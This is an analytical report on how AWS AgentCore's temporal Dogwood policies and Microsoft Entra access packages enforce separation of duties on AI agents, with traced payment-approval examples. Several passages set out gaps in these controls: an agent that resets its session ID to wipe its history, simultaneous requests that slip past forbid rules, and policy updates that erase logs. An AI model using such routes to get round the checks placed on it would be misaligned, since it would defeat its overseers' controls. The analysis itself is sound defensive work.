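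Customers write these rules in Dogwood, an open-source policy language that AWS released in the same month. Dogwood builds on Cedar, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so customers can keep the rules they have. Its main addition is a clause that begins `when temporal`. Cedar's `when` clause tests the current request, while a `when temporal` clause can also test the record of past calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only after an approval. The rule is a `permit` for the action `SellShares`, and its `when temporal` clause contains a condition that looks like this in slightly simplified form:

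```
formerly within 1h ApproveSale::response{
  output.approved: true,
  input.shares: context.input.shares,
  input.stock: context.input.stock,
  eventResource: resource
}
```

The pattern in the braces describes an event that must already have happened. Each line gives a field of the recorded event and, after the colon, the value it must equal. `context.input` always means the current request, so the stock and number of shares in the approval must match those in the sale. The approval tool must also have returned `approved` as true within the past hour.

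### What the policy engine records

AWS's reference pages for the feature carry no dates, but they describe it as it stood between the August release and early December 2026. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, each tool call can produce three kinds of event:

| Event | When the engine records it | Tool data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | For each authorized request | Inputs |
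| `response` | When the tool returns successfully | Inputs and outputs |
| `error` | When a policy denies the request or the tool returns an error | Inputs |

Every event also records the principal that made the request, the resource (in AgentCore, the gateway), a request ID and the session ID. A rule can match the inputs, the outputs and the principal. It must include the line `eventResource: resource`, which limits the match to calls through the same gateway. The schema fixes the session ID to that of the current request, so a rule cannot match events from another session.

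Because the session history can include tool outputs, a rule can check values that don't appear in the agent's requests. For example, if the payment system assigns the number P-17 to a new payment and the tool declares that number as an output field, a later rule can match it. AWS uses the same feature to stop an agent from inventing account numbers. Its example policy permits a transfer only if a balance lookup in the past hour returned the destination account. If the agent looks up one account and tries to pay another, the engine blocks the transfer.

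A temporal rule also depends on ordinary rules. AgentCore denies calls by default, and a denied call produces an `error` event instead of a `response`. Unless another rule permits `ApproveSale`, no approval can succeed, so the share-sale rule never permits anything.

The `error` event covers both policy denials and tool failures. An administrator might want to distinguish them, but the event's schema has no field for the cause. AWS shows a rule that forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine has denied a balance lookup. The rule could sensibly be used to stop an agent that has just tried something it shouldn't, but as written, it would also block transfers during an outage of the balance tool.

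### From the log to a decision

When an agent asks to sell shares, the gateway and its policy engine go through these steps:

1. The gateway receives the call, with its session ID, and passes it to the engine.
2. The engine treats the call as the newest event in the session's log.
3. It checks each temporal condition against the log.
4. It applies Cedar's usual logic to the results, so a matching `forbid` still overrides any `permit`.
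5. After an ALLOW, the gateway forwards the call to the tool, and the engine later records a `response` or an `error`. After a DENY, it records an `error`.

According to InfoQ, Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in the request's context, and the interpreter fills in that field from the session's log before Cedar evaluates the request. Cedar still evaluates a single request, but its decision is now a function f(q, h) of the query q and the log h, rather than f(q). Two identical requests can therefore get different answers if their logs differ.

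The decision is still deterministic, because the same request and log always give the same result. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* adds that the service logs each decision with its context, so a reviewer can see why the service blocked a call. The agent never sees the policy logic.

As an example of the share-sale rule, suppose all the requests in a short session concern the same stock, and another rule permits every call to `ApproveSale`.

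| Time | Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Sell 200 shares | DENY | No approval in the log |
| 10:05 | Approve a sale of 200 | ALLOW | The tool returns `approved: true` |
| 10:10 | Sell 300 shares | DENY | The approval was for 200 |
| 10:12 | Sell 200 shares | ALLOW | All the fields match |
| 10:20 | Sell 200 shares | ALLOW | The same approval still matches |
| 11:10 | Sell 200 shares | DENY | The approval is over an hour old |

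If the tool had returned `approved: false` at 10:05, the engine would still have recorded a `response`, because the tool itself worked, but the pattern's `output.approved` line would not have matched. The sale at 10:20 is more troubling because nothing in the rule uses up an approval. An agent could sell 1,000 shares in five requests after a single approval for 200. The rule also doesn't include `eventPrincipal`, so it makes no difference who called the approval tool.

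### "Formerly", "since", "count" and "sum"

AgentCore's documentation lists four temporal operators. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's operators rest on part of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events and the time between them. In that style, let the session's log be e₁, …, eₖ, recorded at times t₁ ≤ … ≤ tₖ, where eₖ is the current request. Leaving aside what happens at the exact edge of the window, the operators work as follows:

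- `formerly within w P` is true if some event eᵢ matches P and tₖ − tᵢ ≤ w.
- `A since within w B` is true if some event eⱼ matches B, tₖ − tⱼ ≤ w, and A holds at every event after eⱼ, up to and including eₖ.
- `count` gives the number of matching events in the window, and `sum` adds up one of their fields, such as the amount.

The `since` operator can limit an approval to one use. AWS illustrates this with money transfers, using a balance lookup in place of the approval. A transfer is allowed only if an approval completed within the past hour and no transfer has completed since. Once a transfer completes, the next one fails until there is a new approval. For the share sale, the condition that no sale has completed should name the stock, because otherwise selling one company's shares would use up the approval for another's.

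AWS uses `count` to limit an agent to three transfers in five minutes. The rule forbids a transfer when the count exceeds three, and the log already includes the current request, so the fourth transfer fails. In the example for `sum`, the engine forbids a transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. Two transfers of 1,000 pass, but a third fails.

AWS points out that `count` counts events, not distinct principals, so a rule that requires two approvals could accept two from the same party. According to InfoQ, the open-source version of Dogwood has an operator that counts distinct values, `count_distinct_within`. AgentCore's documentation does not list that operator.

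### Choosing between requests and responses

A rule's author has to decide which kind of event to match, and a wrong choice can make the rule useless. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which an agent has a $5,000 limit and sends three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when the engine checks each transfer, because none has finished. The engine allows all three, and $6,000 leaves the account. If the rule adds up requests, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the engine denies the third transfer.

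Matching requests is the cautious choice for limits, but it also counts failed transfers. A transfer that the engine allowed and the bank then rejected still has a `request` event, so it uses up part of the limit even though no money moved.

Some rules have to match responses instead of requests. AWS gives the example of a cool-down, which forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If this rule matched requests, each transfer would match its own request and the engine would forbid all of them. The current transfer has no response yet, so a rule that matches responses matches only earlier transfers.

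The one-use approval rule must match responses for the same reason. If an agent sends two transfers together, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both can use the same approval. AWS advises callers to wait for each response before sending a call that depends on it. This is good advice, but the rule doesn't enforce it.

A company that needs a firmer limit could allow a sale only if it was recently approved and the current request is the only one to sell that stock in the past hour. Two simultaneous sales could not then both pass. However, if a sale failed for technical reasons, the agent could not try again until the hour was up, even with a new approval.

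*Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an AWS tool that converts written policy documents into Dogwood. Policy documents written for people rarely specify whether a limit covers attempted or completed transfers, so someone still has to check which event the generated rule matches. Administrators can also run a temporal policy in log-only mode, which records the engine's decisions without blocking anything.

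### Why mutual exclusion needs two rules

AWS's mutual-exclusion example is the closest of its patterns to a rule about conflicting duties. It prevents an agent from both transferring funds and reading the transaction history within two minutes, whichever comes first. The policy consists of two `forbid` rules:

- Forbid `get_transaction_history` if the log has a `transfer_funds` request from the past two minutes.
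- Forbid `transfer_funds` if the log has a `get_transaction_history` request from the past two minutes.

Each rule covers one order of events. Suppose the administrator writes only the rule against reading the history after a transfer. An agent that reads the history at 10:00 and makes a transfer at 10:01 breaks no rule, because the session contained no transfer when the engine checked the first call, and no rule restricts the second. The engine can refuse the current call but can't undo an earlier one, so each order that the company wants to prevent needs its own rule. With both rules in place, the engine allows whichever call comes first and then refuses the other. Both tools also need an ordinary `permit`, or the engine would refuse both calls.

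The rules match requests so that the block starts immediately, even while the first call is still running. AWS says a `request` event is "recorded for each authorized request". The more natural reading is that "authorized" means the engine allowed the request, in which case a refused attempt to read the history leaves only an `error` and has no further effect. If refused attempts also left a `request` event, an agent that kept retrying the blocked tool would eventually block the permitted one as well. The log-only mode would be an easy way to check which reading is right.

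This exclusion is broader than most companies would want, because neither pattern mentions an account. A transfer from one account blocks the history of every account. An administrator could narrow the rules by adding a field to each pattern:

```
// Pattern in the rule on get_transaction_history
transfer_funds::request{
  eventResource: resource,
  input.fromAccount: context.input.accountId
}

// Pattern in the rule on transfer_funds
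get_transaction_history::request{
  eventResource: resource,
  input.accountId: context.input.fromAccount
}
```

The tool names here are shortened. The rules would then separate the two steps only when both concern the same account, much as Nash and Poland's object-based rule applies to each record individually. Unlike ANSI's dynamic SoD, they would also still apply after a change of role, because the log still contains the earlier call.

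### Policy sessions and the signed token

Each of these rules uses the history of one *policy session*. The caller decides where a session starts, according to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*. The caller's software generates a session ID and sends it in an HTTP header with every request. The ID may contain up to 128 letters, digits and hyphens, and AWS recommends a random one. The gateway creates the session when it first receives the ID and ends it after 24 hours without activity. A caller cannot close a session explicitly.

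Leaving out the ID does not avoid the rules. If the policy engine contains any temporal policy, a request without a session ID fails.

The gateway ties each session to the caller's authenticated principal. If Alice's and Bob's applications send the same session ID, they get separate histories, and neither can use up the other's limits. Histories also stay separate when many users share one application, if each user's identity is in the login token. On a gateway that requires no login, everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history, and AWS calls temporal policies there "advisory only".

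The same caller can choose a new session ID, which starts an empty history. AWS says its rate-limit example is "not a security control against a determined caller". In AWS's code samples, the ID comes from the software around the agent, so it is chosen by the person who writes that software and would not normally be chosen by a language model that only proposes tool calls.

AWS discusses four ways to choose the scope of a session:

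| One session ID for each | Effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation | AWS's recommended starting point; limits reset with each new conversation |
| User | Limits carry over between conversations, but unrelated tasks share them |
| Task, such as processing one order | The history follows the task, and the application must remember which ID belongs to it |
| Request | There is never any history, so temporal policies have almost no effect |

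A request may also pass through several services before it reaches a tool. Many customers run their agents on AgentCore Runtime, Amazon's hosting service, and a user's request then goes through the gateway to the agent and back through the gateway to the tool. AWS keeps the session together with a *workload access token*:

1. The user's application sends the first request with session ID X.
2. The gateway creates a token that contains X and the identity of the original caller, and passes it to Runtime with the request.
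3. When the agent calls a tool, Runtime exchanges the token for a new one. The new token keeps X and the caller's identity and extends the list of services the request has passed through.
4. The gateway that receives the tool call reads the token and checks temporal policies against session X.

AWS signs the token, which expires after 15 minutes. The agent cannot read the token or change the session ID inside it. Its tool calls therefore count towards the session of the person or application that made the original request, and the agent's code does not have to handle the ID.

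AWS says that this arrangement works only within one AWS account and one region. If a request passes through other software, such as a company's own gateway, the customer must write code to make that software forward the token. The gateway's own role also needs permission to obtain tokens. Without it, in AWS's words, "temporal policy enforcement fails". AWS doesn't specify on the page whether the gateway then blocks calls or lets them through, which is worth finding out before relying on a rule.

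A session can span two gateways, and each gateway checks its own temporal policies under the same session ID. But every pattern must include `eventResource: resource`, so a rule on the second gateway should not match a call made through the first. A company that wants to compare two steps would do best to send both through one gateway.

When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, the engine invalidates all of its active temporal sessions. The next request in each one fails with a conflict error, and the caller has to start again with an empty session history. In the share-sale example, an approval from five minutes earlier no longer counts, which is inconvenient but safe. For the mutual-exclusion rules, the restart is unsafe because the engine no longer has a record of the earlier transfer and would allow the agent to read the history.

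### Quotas and costs

AWS sets three quotas on temporal policies:

| Quota | Limit |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies in one policy engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators in one policy | 3 |
| Time window of one condition | 24 hours |

Mutual exclusion uses up the first quota quickly because AWS's way of writing it needs two policies for each pair of conflicting tools, which limits one engine to twelve pairs. Rules also cannot use events from more than 24 hours ago, even though a caller can apparently keep a session open for weeks by sending a request every few hours, since the timeout counts only idle time. The window slides with the current time, so a policy can cap transfers at ten in any 24 hours, but `formerly within` cannot restart the count at midnight. InfoQ lists windows tied to fixed clock times among AWS's plans for Dogwood.

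AWS acknowledges that temporal policies, unlike ordinary Cedar policies, require the engine to store events, and that the time needed to evaluate a rule can depend on the length of the log. AgentCore reports the time spent on temporal rules in milliseconds, so customers can measure the delay in their own use.

The more serious drawback is the loss of automated analysis. Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. The mistaken cool-down rule forbids every transfer, an error that analysis could find before anybody used the rule. Without analysis, an administrator has to find it by testing or careful reading. Some checks remain, since AWS's example command for creating a temporal policy sets the service to reject the policy if validation finds a problem.

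In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical proof to verify that agents will stay within a customer's rules, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. Greenlight looks for gaps and conflicts in those rules, including combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. It would have to analyze sequences of events as well as access to make up for what temporal policies lose.

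### Running Dogwood outside AgentCore

Dogwood's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the code, but AWS intends the interpreter it released in August for exploring and testing the language, not for authorizing real actions. The interpreter evaluates rules against a log, which an operator has to make trustworthy in production. According to InfoQ's summary of the project's documentation, the operator must ensure that timestamps are reliable, events are authentic, and the names of actions and fields stay the same over time. The operator also needs durable storage and a log of decisions, must keep each customer's history separate, and must decide how long to keep records that may contain sensitive data.

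In AgentCore, Amazon does most of this work, since the gateway observes the calls and the policy engine records them. A company that runs Dogwood elsewhere must do the work itself or use newer tools. AWS has since released the Dogwood Local Engine, which it presents as a way to apply temporal rules to agents' actions, and Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that uses Dogwood. In *Strands Box*, Zorz (2026) describes how the sandbox checks an agent's earlier actions before letting it run commands or code or call an outside service.

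## The payment example traced through Amazon's documented rules

With a record of earlier calls available, a company can write its rule against self-approval directly in Dogwood:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___approve_payment",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___create_payment"::response{
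        eventResource: resource,
        output.payment_id: context.input.payment_id
    }
};
```

The rule blocks an approval if a creation call in the past 24 hours returned the payment number in the approval request. It checks the creation call's response because the creation request did not yet contain the number.

The decisions traced below are deduced from AWS's documentation as it stood in August and September 2026 and were not observed on a running gateway.

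The rule doesn't mention A1 or Alice, because the engine searches only the caller's own session. In its guidance on generating Dogwood rules, AWS gives the same reason for leaving the caller's ID out of a rule about identity checks. Adding the line `eventPrincipal: principal` as a precaution might weaken the rule. If A1 and A2 both worked within Alice's session and the engine recorded each agent as the principal of its own calls, the line would exempt A2. AWS defines the field in its event schema as the principal that made the recorded request, but doesn't cover this case.

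The company also needs a plain `permit` for creating payments and another for approving them. A single `permit` that allows approval only under the right conditions would not reliably block other approvals, because one matching `permit` is enough and any other `permit` for the same tool could allow them.

AWS's launch post for temporal policies shows how easily this happens. It gives seven rules for a private banking agent, and several are `permit` rules for the same trading tool. One permits a trade only if the agent fetched a market price in the past 30 seconds. Another permits any trade below $25,000. If a company installed all seven as printed, a $15,000 trade would pass without any price check. Another rule is meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but it uses `unless` where it needs `when`, so it permits trades only when the adviser has been out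 of contact that long.

Mistakes like these are a good reason to trace a rule by hand and then test it. AWS's Greenlight preview should help with the testing, because it shows a team which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). AWS has so far only announced plans to support systems with several agents.

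### Within one session

Suppose A1 creates P-17 at 10:00 on Monday and stays in the same session. P-18 is a payment that B1 created earlier.

| Time | Caller | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A1 | Create a payment of 8,000 euros | ALLOW | The response contains P-17 |
| 10:05 | A1 | Approve P-17 | DENY | The numbers match |
| 10:06 | A1 | Approve P-18 | ALLOW | A1's session has no creation of P-18 |
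| 10:10 | B1 | Approve P-17 | ALLOW | B1's session has no creation of P-17 |

This is the result the company wants. A1 keeps both permissions and loses only the right to approve its own payment. Changing A1's role at 10:04 would make no difference, because the log would still show that A1 created the payment.

The rule covers only creation. If agents can also change the bank account on an existing payment, A1 could redirect P-18 to an account of its choice and then approve it. To prevent this, the company would need a second `forbid`, which could match the request to change the account because that request already contains the payment number.

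### In a later session

The decision in a new conversation depends on the session ID the application sends. The table shows A1's attempts to approve P-17 with a new ID for each conversation and with a stable ID for each user, such as a hash of the user ID.

| Attempt | New ID per conversation | Stable ID |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:05, same conversation | DENY | DENY |
| Monday 15:00, new conversation | ALLOW | DENY |
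| Tuesday 09:30, new conversation | ALLOW | DENY |
| Tuesday 10:30, new conversation | ALLOW | ALLOW |

With a new ID, the history is empty and the rule has nothing to match, which is the silent failure of the NeverDid form.

With a stable ID, the refusal applies across conversations until 10:00 on Tuesday. After that, the creation falls outside the 24-hour window, so A1's 10:30 request from the original example passes even if the session is still open. This is a serious gap for many companies, because a payment created on Friday afternoon and approved on Monday morning gets no protection.

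A company could also close the gap by having its payment system cancel any payment that nobody approves within, say, 23 hours, so that the history outlasts every open payment. Staff would then have to re-enter unapproved payments after each weekend, which may be tolerable for a few large transfers but not for hundreds of supplier invoices.

Stable IDs also reduce speed, because AWS allows only one authorization request at a time in each session. AWS therefore advises customers to keep sessions narrow, but separation of duties needs broad ones. If Alice has several conversations running at once under one ID, only one of their tool calls can be authorized at a time, and the post does not specify whether a second request waits or fails.

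AWS's option of one ID per task is a compromise. The application could derive the ID from the supplier's invoice number, for example `invoice-4471`, and use it in every conversation about that invoice. The creation and the later approval would then share a history, and other invoices would have separate ones. The application must use the right ID every time, because an approval under any other ID starts from an empty history.

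### Two agents working for Alice

Suppose A1 creates P-17 and A2 asks to approve it an hour later. A session is tied to a combination of principal and session ID, so the decision on A2's request depends on whose identity the agents present to the gateway.

| Identity presented | Session ID | A2 approves P-17 | B1 approves P-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's, for both agents | The same for both | DENY | ALLOW |
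| Alice's, for both agents | New for each conversation | ALLOW | ALLOW |
| Each agent's own | The same for both | ALLOW | ALLOW |

Both agents can present Alice's identity through an on-behalf-of flow, in which an application obtains a login token that names the user it is working for. AWS describes this arrangement for a service that runs agents for many customers. If the application also sends Alice's stable session ID, the two agents share one history and A2's approval fails. The engine then treats Alice and her agents as one actor, in Simon and Zurko's terms. Bob's agent presents Bob's identity and can still approve.

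The agents also share a history when one hands work to the other inside Amazon's system. Alice's request might go through the gateway to A1, which calls A2 through the gateway, and A2 then calls the payment tool. According to AWS, the signed token is passed along the whole chain, so the rule should refuse A2 even if the application uses a new ID for each conversation.

If each agent logs in with its own identity, the rule fails. The gateway keeps separate histories for A1 and A2, even when both send the same session ID, so A2's history doesn't include the payment's creation. No setting documented in AWS's pages on temporal policies merges the two histories.

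Separate identities are good practice because they let a company see which agent did what and switch off one agent without disturbing the rest. AWS previewed per-agent identities at its 2026 re:Invent conference, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. But a company that gave its payment agents separate identities could lose its protection against Alice using two of them, unless the gateway still tied their sessions to her.

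### Requiring approval by someone else

The prior-approval test asks for a positive condition. A1 wants to release the money for P-17, and the company wants the engine to refuse until a different party has approved the payment. A first attempt in Dogwood would be a `permit` for `release_payment` with this condition:

```
formerly within 24h
AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___approve_payment"::response{
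    eventResource: resource,
    input.payment_id: context.input.payment_id
}
```

Assume for the moment that this is the company's only temporal rule, and that A1 and B1 present different identities.

| Approvals of P-17 so far | Right answer to A1's release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | DENY | DENY |
| A1's own | DENY | ALLOW |
| B1's | ALLOW | DENY |

The rule wrongly counts A1's own approval, which is in A1's session, and wrongly misses B1's approval, because the engine doesn't check B1's session when A1 requests the release. Adding the rule against self-approval fixes the first error, shown in the middle row, but A1 then can't release P-17 at all, whatever B1 does.

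The company could write a more careful rule in Dogwood, requiring that somebody has approved P-17 and adding a `forbid` that applies if the caller is the one who did. On a gateway with logins, however, the engine would then refuse every release. The history it consults for a request contains only events from the principal making that request, so the only approval it could find is the caller's own, which triggers the `forbid`. This assumes that the principal recorded with each event is the one that owns the session, which is the natural reading.

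Counting approvals doesn't help either. AWS warns that `count` doesn't distinguish between callers, so A1 could reach a threshold of two by approving P-18 twice.

The open-source language can count different values with `count_distinct_within`, and InfoQ reports that its events include the principal that made the request. A rule requiring two different approvers therefore looks possible in that language. In September 2026, AWS still listed only `count` and `sum` for AgentCore. Adding the distinct count to AgentCore would not be enough, because a session with only one principal can never reach a count of two. A company that runs Dogwood itself could feed the engine one log covering everybody, but it would have to maintain that log and make sure it named people, because the rule would otherwise count A1 and A2 as two different approvers.

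On a gateway that requires no login, everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history, so the check on A1's release can take B1's approval into account. But the gateway has no identities, so it cannot distinguish B1's approval from A1's. The rule against self-approval would also block B1 from approving P-17 under a session ID that A1 had used to create it.

The company can still meet the test by changing who releases the money. If A1 creates P-17 and B1 approves and releases it, B1's session contains the approval, so the release goes through. Two parties have handled the payment, but one of them has carried out two of its three steps.

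Otherwise, the payment system can supply the missing fact. Suppose it offers a lookup tool, `get_payment`, whose result includes a field for whether the caller may release the payment. The company would permit the release only if the session contained a recent lookup with the right answer:

```
formerly within 5m
AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___get_payment"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
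    output.payment_id: context.input.payment_id,
    output.caller_may_release: true
}
```

The agent can't forge the answer, because the engine records the tool's output itself. Starting a new session doesn't get around the rule, because the agent has to look the payment up again. With a similar field for approvals, the same design would cover payments older than a day and agents with their own identities, provided the payment system has a record that A1 and A2 both belong to Alice. But the payment system would then keep the history and make the comparison, so it could also block the release itself. The Dogwood rule would be most useful for an older payment system that the company can query but can't easily change.

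### Late, missing and erased events

All the traces so far assume that the log is complete when the engine reads it, but it may not be. The engine records a response only after the tool has finished, so three simultaneous $2,000 transfers can pass a $5,000 cap that adds up responses. The limit of one authorization request at a time would not prevent this, because it covers only the engine's decision, and a transfer can still be running at the bank when the engine moves on to the next request.

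The rule against self-approval also matches responses, so it has the same weakness on a smaller scale. AWS says the engine records a response "shortly after the call completes". If A1 receives the number P-17 and immediately asks to approve that payment, the request could reach the engine before the log shows that A1 created it, and the engine would allow it. AWS's advice to wait for each response works for a `permit`, because a request sent too early fails and the agent can try again. But a `forbid` lets the early request through, so an agent that ignores the advice can approve its own payment.

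A lost reply could do more lasting damage. Suppose the payment system creates P-17 but the connection drops before the gateway receives the result. If the engine records this as an error, the entry contains only the inputs, which don't include P-17. A1 could later find the payment in a list and approve it in the same session.

Both problems disappear if the creation request identifies the payment. The company could change its tools so that the caller supplies a unique reference, such as the invoice number, when creating a payment and again when approving it. The rule could then match the creation's `request` event, which doesn't depend on the payment system's reply. The payment system would have to reject duplicate references, or two payments could share one.

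An administrator can also erase the history by accident. Adding or updating a temporal policy ends every active session on that policy engine, with the following effect on A1:

| Monday | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A1 creates P-17 | ALLOW |
| 11:00 | An administrator adds a temporal rule about refunds | The engine ends all its temporal sessions |
| 11:05 | A1 asks to approve P-17 in its old session | Conflict error |
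| 11:06 | A1's application starts a new session and repeats the request | ALLOW |

Nobody in this example has tried to cheat. A1's application recovers from the error as AWS tells callers to, by starting a new session and sending the request again. A careful company would hold back approvals of all payments created before the change and have people review them. It should also find out whether an application may reuse its stable ID after the error. If not, the application needs a way to move everyone to new IDs together.

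AWS's documentation and launch post differ on what triggers the reset. The documentation mentions adding or updating a temporal policy, while the launch post says that any change to the engine's policies invalidates existing sessions. If the launch post is right and a company also adds an ordinary Cedar `forbid` rule for each new payment, each addition would erase the history that the temporal rule relies on.

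The history also covers only one AWS account and region. If A1 creates P-17 through a gateway in Frankfurt and asks to approve it through one in Ireland, the Irish gateway has no record of the creation. Companies often give each department its own account, so payment entry and payment approval could easily be in different accounts. For temporal policies to control the agent, AWS's documentation requires the gateway and all its targets to be in one account and region.

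### Who chooses the session ID

AWS says in its launch post that agents can't bypass temporal policies, whatever their prompts or the bugs in their code. This seems to conflict with its reference pages, which recommend session limits only for shaping behaviour "within a cooperative session", because a caller can reset them with a new session ID. The warning is about counting calls, but the rule against self-approval has the same weakness because it depends on the same session history.

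The two statements are compatible if the agent and the caller are different programs. Suppose the company's own application logs Alice in, sets her session ID and sends her request through the gateway to an agent on Amazon's hosting service. The signed token then fixes the ID, so even a mistaken or manipulated agent can't alter it and remains tied to its history.

However, many agents call the gateway directly, and the software around the model then sends both the login token and the session ID. AWS's sample is a one-line command that contains both values. An agent that can run commands and read its login token could send the same command with a new session ID. The company can rely on the rule only if the agent cannot access the token.

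The rule can also fail without any bug or attack. If the application follows AWS's recommendation and creates a new session ID for each conversation, Alice can approve her own payment just by opening a new chat window. AWS's phrase "determined caller" overstates how hard the weakness is to exploit, because someone who knows nothing about session IDs could do it by accident.

According to the documentation, a request without a session ID fails if the engine has a temporal policy. The launch post says instead that the service generates an ID for the caller, in which case the history would be empty and the approval would succeed. The documentation is probably the safer guide, since AWS maintains it for the service's users, and the September copy gives the same account.

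If the application is trusted, the rule works as a control against an agent that tries to approve its own recent payment, and against Alice if she can't change the application. The application is then part of the control, so an auditor would need to read the Dogwood rule and also check how the application chooses session IDs and who can edit that code.

The grades below assume a gateway with logins, a trusted application and complete logs. The grade is *enforced* where Amazon keeps the history and the documented conditions can use it, even if the customer has to choose the right session ID.

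| Test | Grade, August to September 2026 | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | Enforced | Approval within 24 hours of creation |
| Later session | Enforced | Same limit, and the application reuses the session ID |
| Two agents of one person | Enforced with the person's identity; buildable with separate identities | With the person's identity, the same limit and a shared session ID; with separate identities, a lookup in the payment system |
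| Prior approval | Buildable | A lookup in the payment system |

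## Identity governance products: conflicts checked when access is granted

Amazon's temporal rules work only with a complete log and the right session ID. A company that can't count on having these could use static SoD instead and give no agent both payment permissions. Identity governance software automates this approach. Companies use it to decide who should have which access, collect approvals for each grant, and withdraw access that people no longer need. Vendors built most of it for employees and have recently begun extending it to agents.

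The software keeps a record of each identity's *entitlements*, meaning its permissions, roles and group memberships in the company's systems. An administrator then enters pairs of entitlements that conflict, often as two lists. List A might contain the permission to create payments and list B the permission to approve them. If E(p) is the set of entitlements that identity p holds, p breaks the rule when

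E(p) ∩ A ≠ ∅ and E(p) ∩ B ≠ ∅.

In words, p holds at least one item from each list. With one item in each list, this is the same as ANSI's constraint ({creator, approver}, 2), but with longer lists the two can differ. If list A contains both "create payment" and "edit payment", one person may hold both because they are in the same list, but an ANSI constraint on all three permissions with n = 2 would forbid that pair.

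The software can test the rule when somebody requests access, when an administrator grants it, or during a later review of the access each identity has. The first two checks can prevent a conflict, while a review can only find an existing one, but a review also catches conflicts that are older than the rule.

### Access packages in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, grants access in bundles called access packages. Microsoft defines a package as a set of resources that a team or project needs, with policies on who can request it, who must approve requests and when the access expires. In the payment example, a "Payment Entry" package could add its holder to a group that may create payments, and a "Payment Approval" package could add its holder to a group that may approve them.

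An administrator can mark one access package as incompatible with another. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management*, read in July 2026, gives the example of a sales application in which nobody should cover both the western and the eastern territory. Each setting works in only one direction, so the administrator has to list each package as incompatible on the other.

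| Setting | Holder of Entry requests Approval | Holder of Approval requests Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Approval lists Entry as incompatible | Refused | Not refused |
| Entry lists Approval as incompatible | Not refused | Refused |
| Both | Refused | Refused |

Amazon's mutual exclusion needs two rules for much the same reason. A missing second setting is easy to overlook because the first one works when tested in the expected order. An administrator can find the gap in Entra's "Incompatible With" view, which shows the other packages that list a given package as incompatible.

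A package can also be incompatible with a security group. In Microsoft's example, employees in the marketing department already have a campaign's material, so the company stops them from requesting a package meant for everyone else. The incompatibility only needs to apply in one direction, since nobody joins the marketing department by requesting a package.

The check stops a user from requesting a conflicting package and stops an administrator from making a new assignment that would create the conflict. For example, if someone holds the package for a development environment and the Production package lists it as incompatible, the manager of the Production package can't assign that package to them until somebody removes the development assignment.

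Microsoft's page doesn't describe any automatic removal of access for people who already hold both packages when an administrator adds the rule. Those users can't request the access again, and the administrator can see how many there are in a column headed "Additional access" and download their names. Microsoft also supplies a script that compares the holders of two packages. If a company turns on the rule without resolving these existing conflicts, some people could still approve their own payments.

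When a company wants an exception, Microsoft suggests creating a third package that contains roles from the other two, such as "Production and development environments". The company can require an extra approval for this package, make it expire sooner and review it more often. An auditor can see exactly who has the exception from the list of people who hold the package. The short-staffed company in the payment example could give one employee such a package for a week in August, but the package wouldn't stop the employee from approving a payment they had created.

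A weakness of the check is that it compares packages, not the permissions inside them. An administrator who put both payment groups into one package by mistake would give every holder both permissions, and Microsoft's page doesn't describe a warning for this. Making Payment Approval incompatible with the *group* of payment creators would catch more conflicts than making it incompatible with the Payment Entry package. It should refuse anyone in the group, including people an administrator added directly or whose membership came from an older directory on the company's own servers.

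### Whether Entra's check covers agents

Agents can receive access packages too. In its guide to packages for agents, read in May 2026, Microsoft describes three ways to get one. The agent can request it through an API, an administrator can assign it directly, or the agent's *sponsor* can request it. A sponsor is the person accountable for decisions about the agent's access and how long the agent stays in use. Requests go through up to three stages of approval. As the access nears its end date, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension or let it lapse.

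Through these packages, an agent can receive membership of security groups, API permissions and certain Entra roles. It can't receive application roles, SAP roles or SharePoint site roles, and a company can't reuse for agents any package that contains them. If the staff's Payment Approval package grants a role inside the payment application, the company needs a separate package for agents. Each package has its own list of incompatible packages, so the administrator would have to set up the conflict again. (Microsoft's sales territories are application roles, so an agent couldn't receive either package in that example.)

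It is less clear whether the incompatibility check applies to agents. The July page on separation of duties refers throughout to "users". That page comes from the documentation for Microsoft's China cloud, and the worldwide edition may be worded differently. The May guide to agent packages covers approval and expiry but doesn't mention the check. Neither does the overview of agent governance that Microsoft had online in June.

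However, Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, part of its Zero Trust security workshop, states that packages bring "approval workflows, expiration policies, and separation of duties checks" to agents' access. This is Microsoft's own advice to customers, so it deserves some weight. But the page mentions the check only briefly, and its reference links don't include the page on separation of duties.

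Microsoft's API reference doesn't settle whether these checks cover agents. The March 2026 version defines incompatible packages as those "whose assigned users are ineligible to be assigned this access package". Read literally, this excludes agents. But Microsoft also describes packages in general on the same page as a way for "one or more users" to get access, and agents do receive them, so the word "users" may predate support for agents. The definition for incompatible groups bars the group's "members", and an agent can be a member of a security group. Read literally, the two definitions mean that the group check covers agents and the package check doesn't, which seems an unlikely design.

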